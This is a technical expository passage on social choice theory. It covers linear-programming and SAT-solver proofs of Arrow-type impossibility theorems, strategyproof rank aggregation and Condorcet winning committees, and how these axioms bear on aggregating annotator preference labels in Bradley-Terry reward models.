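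Constraints that compare only two variables never create a fractional corner. Any fractional solution can be rounded by choosing a threshold between 0 and 1, then setting each variable above it to 1 and the rest to 0. This rounding preserves every constraint of the form d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z). If the threshold is drawn uniformly at random, a variable with value 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3, so the average over all thresholds is the original solution. The fractional solution is therefore an average of 0-1 solutions and cannot be a corner.

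A single isolated triple can give the linear program fractional corners. For example, with two voters and a domain consisting of the orderings xyz, yzx, zxy and xzy, the program has nine 0-1 corners and two fractional ones.

| Variable | First fractional corner | Second fractional corner |
|---|---|---|
| d(x, y) | 0 | 1/2 |
| d(y, x) | 1/2 | 1 |
| The other four | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The isolated triple is xzy, and its constraint is d(x, z) + d(z, y) ≤ 1 + d(x, y). At the first fractional corner, both sides equal 1. Other constraints that hold with equality there force all the variables except d(x, y) to be equal, so each is 1/2.

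Seven of the nine 0-1 corners are rules without a dictator, and three of those treat the two voters alike. Each of these three follows the voters wherever they agree and settles every disagreement by a fixed ordering (xzy, yxz or zyx). All three axioms can therefore hold together for two voters on this domain, although it contains the three rankings that produce Condorcet's cycle.

The first fractional corner also describes a random rule. For example, if voter 1 ranks the alternatives xzy and voter 2 ranks them yzx, the rule returns yxz or zyx with equal probability. Every other profile also has a lottery over rankings that matches the corner's values. But drawing one of the nine rules at random cannot produce these probabilities, because a corner is not an average of other solutions. So on this domain, some random rules satisfy the axioms but are not lotteries over deterministic rules that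 satisfy them.

Extra inequalities can cut off fractional corners without losing any rules. Here it suffices to add

d(y, z) + d(z, x) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, x) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y).

The first fractional corner violates the left inequality, because 1 is greater than 1/2, and the second violates the right one, because 3/2 is greater than 1. Sethuraman and colleagues give a general method for finding such inequalities. They checked every domain of three or four alternatives (3,315 essentially different cases for four), and with the inequalities added, every corner was a rule. They suspect that the method fails for five or more alternatives.

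Without the additions, the relaxation can have solutions that are not mixtures of actual rules. In one example, each voter may hold any of seven rankings of four alternatives: wyzx, wzxy, xywz, xzyw, ywzx, yzxw and zwxy. The relaxation has a solution in which d(x, y) is 0, d(y, x) is 1 and every other variable is 1/2. No mixture of the two dictatorships gives these values, and the integer program shows that no other rule exists.

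### Single-peaked domains

Linear programming is enough when the domain contains all rankings that are single-peaked on a given line. The proof again uses random thresholds, but this time there are two, Z and 1 − Z, with Z drawn between 0 and 1. If a lies to the left of b, the proof rounds d_S(a, b) up to 1 when it exceeds Z, and rounds d_S(b, a) up to 1 when it is at least 1 − Z. It rounds everything else down to 0. Opposite variables such as d_S(a, b) and d_T(b, a), where T contains everyone outside S, add up to 1 before the rounding, so exactly one of them becomes 1.

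We still have to check that rounding never creates a cycle. Let x, y and z lie on the line in that order. Nobody ranks y last, so each voter holds xyz, yxz, yzx or zyx. Let H be the voters who prefer x to y and J those who prefer z to x. If everyone with zyx switches to yzx, H and J stay the same, but all voters prefer y to z. By Pareto efficiency, the middle term of the cycle inequality for this new profile is 1, so d_H(x, y) + d_J(z, x) ≤ 1. Since the two thresholds add up to 1, at most one of these variables rounds to 1, so the sum of the three terms cannot exceed 2. A similar argument excludes the reverse cycle. As before, the average of the rounded solutions is the original solution, so no corner is fractional.

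Rounding turns the coin toss between two voters into one of two rules. If Z is below 1/2, the rule settles every disagreement in favor of the alternative further to the left, and otherwise in favor of the one further to the right. Both rules are anonymous on the single-peaked domain. The value 1/2 is here the average of two rules that satisfy all three axioms, whereas on the unrestricted domain it is all that remains when no such rule exists.

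Rounding preserves anonymity because the thresholds do not depend on who belongs to a group, so groups with equal values before rounding have equal values afterward. The relaxed program always has an anonymous solution in which a group of r out of n voters has the value r/n. Rounding this solution produces a rule that satisfies all three axioms for any number of voters.

Hervé Moulin characterized such rules when they are also monotonic, which means that extra support for x over y never hurts x. Each rule adds n − 1 imaginary voters with fixed rankings to the n real ones and then takes a majority vote on every pair, as Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra explain in *Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions* (2006). With two real voters there is one imaginary voter, who ranks the alternatives from left to right in one of the two rules just described and from right to left in the other. Sethuraman,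 Teo and Vohra extend Moulin's theorem to any domain that cannot produce a majority cycle and that contains some ranking together with its reverse.

The 2003 paper claimed that all corners are rules on every single-peaked domain, including domains that omit some single-peaked rankings. Sato and Yamamoto refuted this with an example in which two voters may each rank six alternatives either as uvwxyz or in reverse. The linear program for this example has a corner with several values of 1/2. The 2003 proof fails here because a voter who ranks zyx has no ranking with yzx to switch to. They repair the theorem by requiring that in every set of three alternatives, either all voters agree on some pair or no triple is isolated. The full single-peaked domain meets this condition. Under the same condition, they prove the same result for domains where, in every set of three alternatives, one is never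 ranked first among the three, and for domains where one is never ranked in the middle.

### What an infeasible program proves

If a linear program has no solution, a short calculation can always prove it. By Farkas' lemma, a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them up to obtain 0 ≤ −1. Any solution would also satisfy this sum, so the multipliers prove that no solution exists. Solvers can report the multipliers, and anyone can check them by multiplication and addition without trusting the solver. The multipliers should be exact fractions, since rounding errors could hide a mistake.

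The relaxation is feasible on every domain when the only axioms are Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity. Copying any one voter's ranking satisfies the first two, and averaging these solutions over all voters satisfies all three. A further requirement can make the relaxation infeasible. For example, if a committee of three requires that any two members who agree on a pair prevail, then s₂ is 1 for every pair, which violates the cycle inequality for the profile xyz, yzx, zxy.

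To prove that the three axioms conflict, a solver can split the problem into cases. With two voters, s₁(x, y) must be either 1 or 0. These are the multipliers for the case in which it is 1:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| s₁(x, y) − s₁(x, z) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| s₁(x, z) − s₁(y, z) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| s₁(y, z) − s₁(y, x) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| s₁(x, y) + s₁(y, x) ≤ 1 | 1 |
| −s₁(x, y) ≤ −1 | 2 |

The variables on the left cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to 1 − 2, so the sum is 0 ≤ −1. If s₁(x, y) is 0, then s₁(y, x) is 1, and the same table works with x and y exchanged. Together, the two tables prove that no rule exists for two voters. In larger programs, each case may need to be split again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

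The possible outcomes differ in how much they settle:

| Outcome | What it proves |
|---|---|
| The relaxation has no solution | No rule meets the demands, and one set of multipliers proves it |
| The relaxation has a solution and all its corners are 0-1 | A rule exists, and any corner describes one |
| The relaxation has a solution but may have fractional corners | Nothing about whether a rule exists |
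| The integer program has a solution | The solution is itself a rule |
| The integer program has no solution | No rule exists for this domain and number of voters, and the multipliers for all cases prove it |

Linear programs can also test whether a particular data set forces a reward model to violate an axiom, and Farkas' lemma applies to these tests as well. However, each such test covers only one way of fitting scores to one set of comparisons, while the programs in this section cover all aggregation rules.

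### Limits of the method

To write down the program, we need to know which orders of three alternatives occur in the domain. This is easy if the domain is given as a list of rankings. But a domain may be far too large to list, and may instead be described briefly by forbidden triples, such as "nobody ranks x first, z second and y third among these three". The single-peaked domain can be described this way, by forbidding anyone from ranking the middle one of any three alternatives on the line last among the three.

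Sethuraman and colleagues show that, for arbitrary lists of forbidden triples, it is NP-complete to decide whether any admissible ranking places three given alternatives in a given order. No efficient general method is known for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses betweenness, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some ordering satisfies a list of demands such as "y lies between x and z". Each demand forbids four of the six orders of x, y and z, so a fast method for the question about triples would also solve betweenness quickly. Even writing down the inequalities can therefore be hard for domains specified by forbidden triples. This is a worst-case result, and domains with a clear structure, such as single-peaked ones, avoid the difficulty.

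A program's result for one number of voters may also not hold for another. Whether a domain has a non-dictatorial rule for two voters determines whether it has one for any larger number. Muller claimed in 1982 that a domain with an anonymous, monotonic rule for three voters has one for every larger number. In *Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions*, Sethuraman and colleagues refute this with a domain on which such rules exist only when the number of voters is odd. They also prove that no larger odd number could replace three in Muller's claim. A program that finds an anonymous, monotonic rule for 101 voters may therefore find none for 102.

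## Testing the axioms with logic solvers and over all electorate sizes

A result for one number of voters extends to other numbers only if a proof connects them. In *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, Tang and Lin (2009) use a computer to check Arrow's theorem for two voters and three alternatives, then extend the result to all larger numbers of voters and alternatives with an induction proved by hand.

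### The smallest case

Two voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can produce 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, so there are 6^36, or about 10^28, possible rules. A computer checking a billion rules per second would need more than 300 billion years to check them all.

Tang and Lin's program builds rules one profile at a time. It picks an ordering for the first profile, then for the second, and goes back and tries another as soon as a choice conflicts with Pareto efficiency or independence. A conflict among the first few profiles eliminates every rule that shares those choices. The search took less than a second and found two rules, each of which copies one voter's ordering.

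Tang and Lin confirmed this with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that determines whether a list of clauses can all be true at once. Each clause is a statement of the form "this is true, or that is false, or ...". A common encoding has one variable for each pair of a profile and an ordering, which is true if the rule returns that ordering on that profile.

| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
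| The rule returns an ordering on profile P | At least one of P's variables is true |
| It returns only one | Of any two of P's variables, at least one is false |
| Pareto efficiency | A variable is false if its ordering reverses a unanimous preference |
| Independence | If every voter orders a and b alike in P and Q, and orderings r and s disagree on a and b, then "r on P" or "s on Q" is false |

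The smallest case has 216 variables, and Pareto efficiency makes 114 of them false. Anonymity needs no clauses, because profiles that differ only in who holds which ranking can share their variables. This reduces the 36 profiles to 21. The encoding can express any axiom that relates finitely many profiles, whereas the integer program over decisive groups covers only rules that satisfy independence.

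Chatterjee and Sen (2014) report in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* that 94 of the 6^36 rules satisfy independence when Pareto efficiency is not required. Six of these always return the same ranking, four copy or reverse one voter's ranking, and 84 fix one alternative at the top or bottom. The same kinds of rules appear with three voters. Tang and Lin read through the list, guessed a general theorem, and proved it by the same kind of induction. Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have conjectured the theorem without a computer.

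### What an unsatisfiable set of clauses shows

When a solver finds that no rule satisfies the axioms, researchers look for a minimal unsatisfiable set to learn why. This is a group of clauses that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. It shows which profiles and which uses of the axioms produce the contradiction.

The smallest case, with two voters and three alternatives, can be worked out by hand. Let p, q and r be the statements that the collective ranking puts a above b, b above c, and a above c, respectively, when the voters disagree about that pair. Under independence and anonymity, each statement has the same truth value in every profile where the voters disagree about the pair. Six profiles then produce the contradiction.

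| The two rankings | Both voters prefer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| acb, bac | a to c | p or q |
| abc, bca | b to c | if p, then r |
| abc, cab | a to b | if q, then r |
| acb, cba | c to b | if r, then p |
| bac, cba | b to a | if r, then q |
| bca, cab | c to a | not both p and q |

The first line requires p or q. Either one implies r, and r implies both p and q, which the last line forbids. All six profiles are necessary. Without the first, for example, p, q and r can all be false, which means the rule settles every disagreement by the fixed ordering cba. That rule works on the other 20 profiles and fails only on the profile acb, bac, where it would have to put b above a, c above b, and a above c.

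A minimal set is not necessarily unique or the smallest possible, and it may still be too long to read. Many computer proofs about voting reduce to fewer than 20 profiles, but the theorem on strategyproof rankings discussed below needs about 200.

### From the smallest case to all larger ones

For the induction step, Tang and Lin assume there is a rule for four or more alternatives that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence and has no dictator. To get a rule for one alternative fewer, they add the missing alternative at the bottom of every voter's ranking, apply the larger rule, and delete that alternative from the result. The smaller rule also satisfies both axioms, but it might have a dictator.

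Suppose that leaving out b makes voter 1 a dictator. The larger rule has no dictator, so on some profile it ranks d above c although voter 1 prefers c to d. Tang and Lin then leave out e, an alternative different from b, c and d, instead of b. Voter 1 is not a dictator under this new rule, because c and d are both still present. Nobody else is either, because the two smaller rules share at least two alternatives, and voter 1 always decides how those are ranked. So some alternative can always be left out without creating a dictator. The argument requires at least four alternatives, so the reduction stops at three.

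Tang and Lin remove a voter by making one voter copy another. There are three ways to do this with any three voters, and a table of eight cases shows that at least one of them leaves the rule without a dictator. A non-dictatorial rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence for a thousand voters and fifty alternatives could therefore be reduced step by step to one for two voters and three alternatives, but the search found none. Since an anonymous rule has no dictator on the unrestricted domain, Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity also conflict for every number of voters above one.

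### Searching combinations of axioms

Tang and Lin needed new induction lemmas for each theorem. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2011) replaced these lemmas with a single theorem that covers every axiom of a certain logical form. If such axioms conflict for some number of objects, they conflict for every larger number.

They study how a person who ranks single objects should rank sets of objects when she will receive one object from the set but cannot choose which. The dominance axiom requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another axiom, also called independence but different from Arrow's, requires that adding the same new object to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that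 no ordering of sets satisfies both axioms when there are six or more objects.

Geist and Endriss took 20 axioms from the literature and tested all of their roughly one million combinations for up to eight objects. They found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, meaning that the conflict disappears if any axiom is dropped or if there are fewer objects. Some of the 84 were already known or follow easily from known results. One of the new ones involves four axioms that a paper from 2000 had claimed were consistent. A 2003 correction identified a mistake in that paper but did not show that the four axioms conflict.

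### Where the method stops

Each formula covers a fixed number of voters, and the formulas grow quickly with that number. With four alternatives, an anonymous rule must handle 300 profiles for two voters, 17,550 for four, and about 93 million for ten. A solver can therefore check only small electorates, and results for larger ones depend on the induction.

Induction from the smallest case may not be possible. For example, Chatterjee and Sen call a domain dictatorial if every method on it that chooses a single winner, respects unanimity and gives voters no reason to lie is a dictatorship. They confirmed with a solver that only the unrestricted domain is dictatorial when there are three alternatives. Far smaller domains are also dictatorial when there are more alternatives, so generalizing from the smallest case would be misleading. They also point out that some problems have no finite smallest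 case, for example because a rule that returns lotteries can choose among infinitely many probabilities.

Having one voter copy another also usually makes the reduced rule non-anonymous, because the copied voter's ranking counts twice. This doesn't affect Tang and Lin's proof, because they only need to avoid a dictator. When a theorem depends on anonymity, researchers usually copy every voter equally often, but this extends a result for n voters only to multiples of n.

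### Strategyproof rankings

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) proves a theorem that depends on anonymity in this way. It replaces independence with strategyproofness, which means that no voter can bring the collective ordering closer to their true ranking by reporting a false one. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree.

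Kemeny's rule violates this condition with four alternatives. Suppose five voters have the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The rule returns dabc, which disagrees with the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs. If that voter reports cbda instead of bcda, then cdab, dacb and acdb tie for first place. If the rule breaks the tie in favor of cdab, the result disagrees with the fourth voter's true ranking on only three pairs.

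Eberl and Lederer prove that no rule with strict rankings as input and output is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof in either of these cases:

- there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters
- there are exactly four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of four

The paper's abstract mentions only "at least four alternatives", but the theorem also restricts the number of voters. With four alternatives and either three or five voters, the solver found rules that satisfy all three axioms. For five or more alternatives and an odd number of voters, the theorem does not settle whether such rules exist. Eberl and Lederer can exclude them for three or more voters if they strengthen Pareto efficiency to require that a rank above b whenever all voters but one prefer a.

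The computer proved two base cases, one with five alternatives and two voters and the other with four alternatives and four voters. The formula for the first has 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that the clauses cannot all hold. An induction done by hand extends the base cases to more alternatives and voters. Extra alternatives go at the bottom of every voter's ranking, and Pareto efficiency keeps them at the bottom of the result. Extra voters are copies of the original ones. Copying each of two voters equally often can reach any even number of voters, but no odd number.

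A bug in the program that writes the clauses could invalidate such a proof, so Eberl and Lederer published the code and checked the entire theorem, including the induction, with Isabelle, a proof assistant that verifies each deduction from the axioms. They also extracted a readable proof of the first base case, but it runs to more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The solver's argument for the second base case involves thousands of profiles, and they give no readable version. The Isabelle check leaves little doubt that the theorem is true, but a reader learns much less about why than from the six-line table above.

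The impossibility disappears if anonymity is replaced with the weaker requirement that there be no dictator, because earlier work found rules without a dictator that are Pareto efficient and strategyproof. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, still holds under this weaker requirement. With up to three alternatives, Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking satisfies all three axioms. The result also assumes that voters compare orderings by counting pairs. For any number of alternatives, Kemeny's rule meets a slightly weaker condition than strategyproofness: a voter cannot, by misreporting, produce an ordering that lies between their true ranking and the result of reporting honestly.

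Eberl and Lederer proved a related theorem by hand, using only 12 profiles. It concerns pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the majority preferences whenever they form an ordering. No strategyproof rule has this property when there are at least four alternatives and the number of voters is either odd and at least nine, or even and at least 18. With exactly four alternatives, a computer proof lowers the minimum to three voters.

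These theorems show that some voter can gain by lying, but not how much. The extended version of *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) calculates the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter. With five alternatives, the factor is between 5 and 10 for Kemeny's rule. It has no upper limit for the Borda count, because a voter who disagrees with the honest result on every pair may still gain by lying. For a rule that orders alternatives by the worst position any voter gives them, the factor is 3. These are worst cases over electorates of any size, so they don't show how often a voter could gain.

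### Replacing voters with shares

*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) describes an electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking, so the number of voters does not have to be fixed. Every electorate has such shares, and any set of fractions that add up to 1 describes an electorate of some finite size. A voter may be a person who evaluates AI models or a benchmark task that ranks them.

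Their programs choose a committee of k alternatives from m instead of an ordering. An outsider's support against a committee is the share of voters who prefer that outsider to every member. If no outsider has support of one half or more, the committee is a Condorcet winning set. The program looks for the electorate in which even the best committee faces the strongest possible challenger. It is a mixed-integer program, meaning that only some of its variables must be whole numbers. It maximizes α under these constraints:

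| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The shares x(s) of all rankings s describe an electorate | Σ x(s) = 1, with x(s) ≥ 0 |
| Each committee W has one designated challenger | Σ y(W, c) = 1 over all c outside W, with y(W, c) equal to 0 or 1 |
| The challenger's support is at least α | Σ x(s) + 1 − y(W, c) ≥ α, summing over rankings s that place c above all of W |

If y(W, c) is 1, the last constraint requires c to have support of at least α against W. If it is 0, the constraint always holds, because α cannot exceed 1. With one seat and three alternatives, the maximum is 2/3, which the program reaches when abc, bca and cab each have a third of the voters. This table gives the maximum for other sizes, as a range where the solver ran out of time:

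| Alternatives | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.524 | 0.353 to 0.400 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.532 to 0.600 | 0.375 to 0.444 |

With up to five alternatives, some committee of two is always a Condorcet winning set, but with six there may be none of that size. With up to eight alternatives, some committee of three always suffices, for any number of voters. An earlier search with a SAT solver had to fix the number of voters and went no higher than 12. The new solver works with rounded numbers, to a tolerance of one in a million, but its highest bound for three seats, 0.444, is far enough below one half that rounding is unlikely to matter.

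The method needs much more computation as the number of alternatives grows, since eight alternatives already have 40,320 rankings. For a committee of k members, the program can merge rankings that differ only in their last k places, which leaves 6,720 when k is three, but it gave no informative bounds beyond eight alternatives. For any number of alternatives, researchers have proved that some committee of five is always a Condorcet winning set, but they don't know whether three or four members would always be enough.

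### Joint satisfiability over every electorate

With many alternatives, an electorate can give every committee a challenger whose support is arbitrarily close to 2/(k + 1). Researchers conjecture that every electorate has a committee for which every outsider's support is below that threshold, so Zilberstein and colleagues call such a committee stable. They ask whether stability is compatible with axioms of proportional representation, such as Rank-PJR+. If a group of at least a fraction ℓ/k of the voters all rank the same outsider among their top r alternatives, Rank-PJR+ requires at least ℓ committee members to each be in the top r of someone in the group.

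Neither stability nor Rank-PJR+ implies the other. If everyone ranks the alternatives acb, the committee of a and b is stable because nobody prefers c to a. But it violates Rank-PJR+, because every voter ranks c in the top two, which include only one committee member. Now suppose half the voters rank the alternatives bac, the other half rank them cba, and the only seat goes to a. This satisfies Rank-PJR+ although every voter prefers b to a, so Rank-PJR+ does not guarantee even Pareto efficiency.

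To test whether a different committee could have both properties, Zilberstein and colleagues change the program so that every committee must either face a challenger with support of at least α or violate Rank-PJR+. With up to six alternatives, the maximum α stays below 2/(k + 1), so every electorate has a committee that is stable and satisfies Rank-PJR+. The maximum is also the same as without the Rank-PJR+ requirement, so adding it doesn't weaken the worst-case stability guarantee. The question remains open for more than six alternatives.

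The approach works because both properties concern one profile at a time. If every electorate has a suitable committee, a rule can pick one for each without restricting its choices for the others. The rule is also anonymous, because the shares do not record who holds which ranking. Arrow's independence would link the choices, because it relates a rule's results on different profiles. The program contains only one electorate, so this condition cannot be expressed in it. Adding it would require variables for the rule's result on every possible electorate, and there are infinitely many.

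## What changes when the preference data are finite and discrete

Independence constrains how a rule's results on different profiles relate, but a preference data set records a single profile, and usually only part of it. A limited number of annotators supply the labels, most pairs get one label or none, and each label records only which of two responses the annotator preferred. Each of these facts affects what the axioms require or how a developer can test them.

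### A data set is one profile

To check Pareto efficiency on a pair that every annotator labeled the same way, the developer only needs to compare the two scores. To check independence or anonymity, the developer must alter labels to create a second profile, then refit the model.

To test independence, the developer keeps every label on a and b, changes labels on other pairs, refits the model, and checks whether a and b switch places. In the earlier Borda example, profile P turns into profile Q when two of the five voters replace bca with bac. This changes 2 of the 15 labels, both comparing a with c, and the fitted scores go from b above a to a above b. One such reversal refutes independence, but refits without a reversal are much weaker evidence that it holds, because five voters can rank three responses in 7,776 ways. Two training runs of a neural network on identical labels may order a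 close pair differently, so the developer also needs several refits on the original labels for comparison.

One can test anonymity by swapping all of two annotators' labels and checking whether the result changes. The pooled Bradley-Terry loss always passes because it doesn't depend on who supplied each label. The test is informative only for methods that use annotators' identities, for example to weight annotators by reliability.

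Economists once argued about whether a single profile could produce Arrow's conflict. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson wanted to rank social states for people whose preferences are fixed, and Samuelson held that a condition about what would happen if tastes changed was irrelevant to that task. In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for one fixed profile. They replaced independence with the requirement that if, within the profile, every voter orders a and b the same way as c and d, the collective ordering must also order the two pairs the same way. They also assumed a diverse profile, in which every possible combination of voters' rankings of three alternatives occurs for some three alternatives on the list. Under these assumptions, Pareto efficiency again leads to a dictator.

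With anonymity, the condition requires pairs with the same vote count to have the same result. Three voters and four alternatives are then enough for a contradiction, for example when the voters' rankings are adbc, bcad and cadb.

| Preference | Voters who hold it |
|---|---|
| a over b | 1 and 3 |
| b over c | 1 and 2 |
| c over a | 2 and 3 |
| d over b | 1 and 3 |
| a over d | all three |

If a 2 to 1 majority always won, or always lost, then a, b and c would form a cycle. So a 2 to 1 vote must produce a tie. Then a ties with b and b ties with d, so by transitivity a ties with d, even though all three voters prefer a to d.

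The condition can be tested without refitting anything. On this profile the Borda scores are 6 for a, 5 for c, 4 for b and 3 for d. The Borda count, like a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response, ranks a above b, in line with the majority, but ranks c above b against an equally large majority. The conflicting patterns can also come from different prompts. If the three voters rank the responses to one prompt abc, bca and cab, every 2 to 1 vote in the data set has to count as a tie. If they rank the responses to another prompt xyz, yxz and xzy, then x ties with y and y with z, so x must tie with z, although everyone prefers x to z.

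This within-profile condition is a strong form of neutrality, and Samuelson rejected it in 1977. Suppose two people share a hundred chocolates and each wants as many as possible. If moving one chocolate from a person who has them all to the other is an improvement, the condition implies that moving the remaining 99 is too, because the same person gains and the same person objects each time. A developer who wants risky answers to need larger majorities must reject this condition as well as ordinary neutrality.

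### Infinitely many voters, and awkward finite numbers

The proof of Arrow's theorem kept splitting decisive groups until a single voter remained, which works only if there are finitely many voters. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that, with infinitely many, a rule can satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence without a dictator. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann described the decisive groups of such rules. They form an ultrafilter, a family of groups with these properties:

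- any group that contains a decisive group is decisive
- the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive
- for every group, either the group or the rest of the electorate is decisive, but not both

Given an ultrafilter of decisive groups and strict rankings, the rule places a above b when the voters who prefer a to b form a decisive group. The result is transitive because the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive. If one decisive group prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, everyone in their overlap prefers a to c. In a finite electorate, exactly one voter belongs to every decisive group, and that voter is the dictator. When there are infinitely many voters, every decisive group can be infinite, so there need not be a dictator.

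Such a rule keeps a limited form of anonymity. The result stays the same if finitely many voters exchange rankings, or even if they adopt entirely new ones. But infinitely many exchanges can reverse it. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the odd-numbered voters or the even-numbered voters are decisive. Suppose all the odd-numbered voters prefer a to b and all the even-numbered voters prefer b to a. If voter 1 exchanges rankings with voter 2, voter 3 with voter 4, and so on, the collective order of a and b is reversed.

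Such a rule also treats voters unequally in another way. If we divide a continuous population into a thousand or a million parts of equal size, exactly one part is decisive. Kirman and Sondermann called this an invisible dictator. Reiju Mihara showed in 1997 that for voters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no algorithm can compute the rule's pairwise decisions unless the rule has an ordinary dictator. Developers therefore get no usable procedure from assuming an infinite electorate. Maskin's continuum of voters is a different idealization, because the result depends only on the share of voters who hold each ranking, which preserves full anonymity.

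In a finite electorate, the exact number of voters can matter even without requiring independence. *Anonymous and neutral majority rules* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2014) shows that an anonymous and neutral rule that always returns a strict ordering of m alternatives exists exactly when no prime number up to m divides the number of voters. With three alternatives, such a rule exists for five voters but not for nine, because nine is divisible by three.

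Having nine voters does not rule out ties, because three can hold abc, three bca and three cab. Anonymity and neutrality then force a three-way tie, as in the earlier case with one voter for each ranking.

With five voters, this obstacle never arises. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a changes every strict ranking, and repeating it three times restores the original. This renaming can therefore leave a profile unchanged only if the voters divide into three equal groups. Swapping two alternatives requires two equal groups. Five is not divisible by 2 or 3, so every profile differs from all its renamed versions. We can therefore construct a rule by choosing any ordering for one version and obtaining the others by renaming. Anonymity leaves 252 distinct profiles for five voters, which fall into 42 sets of six renamed versions, so there are 6^42, or about 5 × 10^32, such rules. Many of them are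 also Pareto efficient, because the ordering we choose for each set can respect every unanimous preference.

More alternatives make the test harder to pass. For example, 1,001 equals 7 × 11 × 13, so 1,001 annotators pass with up to six responses and fail with seven. Reward models can avoid the problem by giving equal scores, but a neural network rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. On a symmetric profile, its ordering therefore depends on something other than preferences, such as its random initialization.

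Sethuraman and colleagues found a domain that admits rules only for odd numbers of voters. This restriction has a different cause, because their rules need not be neutral. They require Pareto efficiency, independence, anonymity and monotonicity. With an even number of voters, half can oppose the other half on x and y, and anonymity then requires the same winner whichever half prefers x. The rule therefore needs a fixed tie-breaking order for every pair, and these orders must be compatible on all profiles. If a domain cannot produce a majority cycle, adding one imaginary voter with a fixed ranking provides such tie-breaking orders. The odd-only domain must therefore allow majority cycles. Allowing ties in the collective ordering does not remove the dependence on the number of voters. Sethuraman and colleagues also prove that, under some additional conditions on the domain, if rules exist for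 two voters and for three, they exist for every larger number.

### Pairs with only one label

The results so far assume complete rankings, but Dai and Fleisig point out that preference data lack them. Recent papers define Pareto efficiency for such data in different ways.

Hollender and Kraiczy represent each voter by a finite list of comparisons and require the model to respect a comparison only if it appears on every voter's list. So a pair labeled by only one of fifty annotators imposes no requirement. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply this requirement whenever all existing labels on a pair agree, so if each pair has one label, every label counts as unanimous.

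The second definition can make the axiom impossible to satisfy. Preferences that all voters share never form a cycle, because voters who all rank a above b and b above c also rank a above c. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* relies on this when it breaks majority cycles by dropping some majority preferences but never a unanimous one. But if three annotators with the rankings abc, bca and cab label one pair each, their labels can form a cycle, as shown earlier. Each pair then looks unanimous because it has only one label, and no ordering respects all three labels.

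Xiao and colleagues report that reward modeling violates Pareto efficiency in this case, because the fitted scores of a, b and c are equal. We can infer little about the Bradley-Terry loss from this violation, since every other ordering of the three responses would also contradict a label. Under the first definition, there is no violation.

They obtain a more favorable result for majorities. Suppose exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, and each response has a free score. If the labels form an ordering, the fit returns it. If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest score. The reason is a simple property of the Bradley-Terry loss. At the minimum, the number of comparisons that response i wins equals the number that the model expects it to win:

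wins(i) = Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))), summed over all other responses j

The right-hand side is larger for a response with a higher score, so the scores rank the responses by their number of wins. A response that wins every comparison has the most wins, and labels that form an ordering of m responses give them m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0 wins. In either case the loss has no minimum, because raising the score of the unbeaten response always reduces the loss further. A small penalty on large scores creates a minimum without changing the order.

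Xiao and colleagues present this as an explanation of why training on human feedback works well despite its theoretical defects. But the theorem concerns the majority of the labels on each pair, and here a single person's label is the majority. Suppose 60 percent of a large population rank three responses abc and 40 percent rank them cba, so the majority ordering is abc. If a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the three labels match abc 21.6 percent of the time. They form a cycle 24 percent of the time, although the population has no majority cycle, and otherwise give one of the other five orderings. With 25 labels per pair, the majority labels would match abc about 61 percent of the time.

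The OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite may avoid cycles for another reason. Its labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot form a cycle, and the fit with free scores returns that person's ranking. The procedure then amounts to picking a random annotator as dictator for that prompt. Xiao and colleagues argue that labelers don't have to rank consistently, in which case cycles remain possible.

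They concede that the good behavior on single labels is "largely incidental", a result of the cost of collecting more. For data with several labels per pair, they propose replacing each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. With complete rankings and free scores, this satisfies Pareto efficiency and returns the majority ordering if one exists. In profile P, where three voters hold abc and two hold bca, the new labels give abc, whereas the standard fit puts b first. The method still violates independence, as Arrow's theorem requires, and it treats a majority of 51 to 49 the same as one of 100 to 0.

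Extra labels also help to separate real unanimity from apparent unanimity, but slowly, and a sample can never establish that a whole population agrees. If five randomly chosen annotators agree on a pair, up to 45 percent of the population could still disagree with them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 unanimous labels, the figure is still 3 percent.

### How likely majority cycles are

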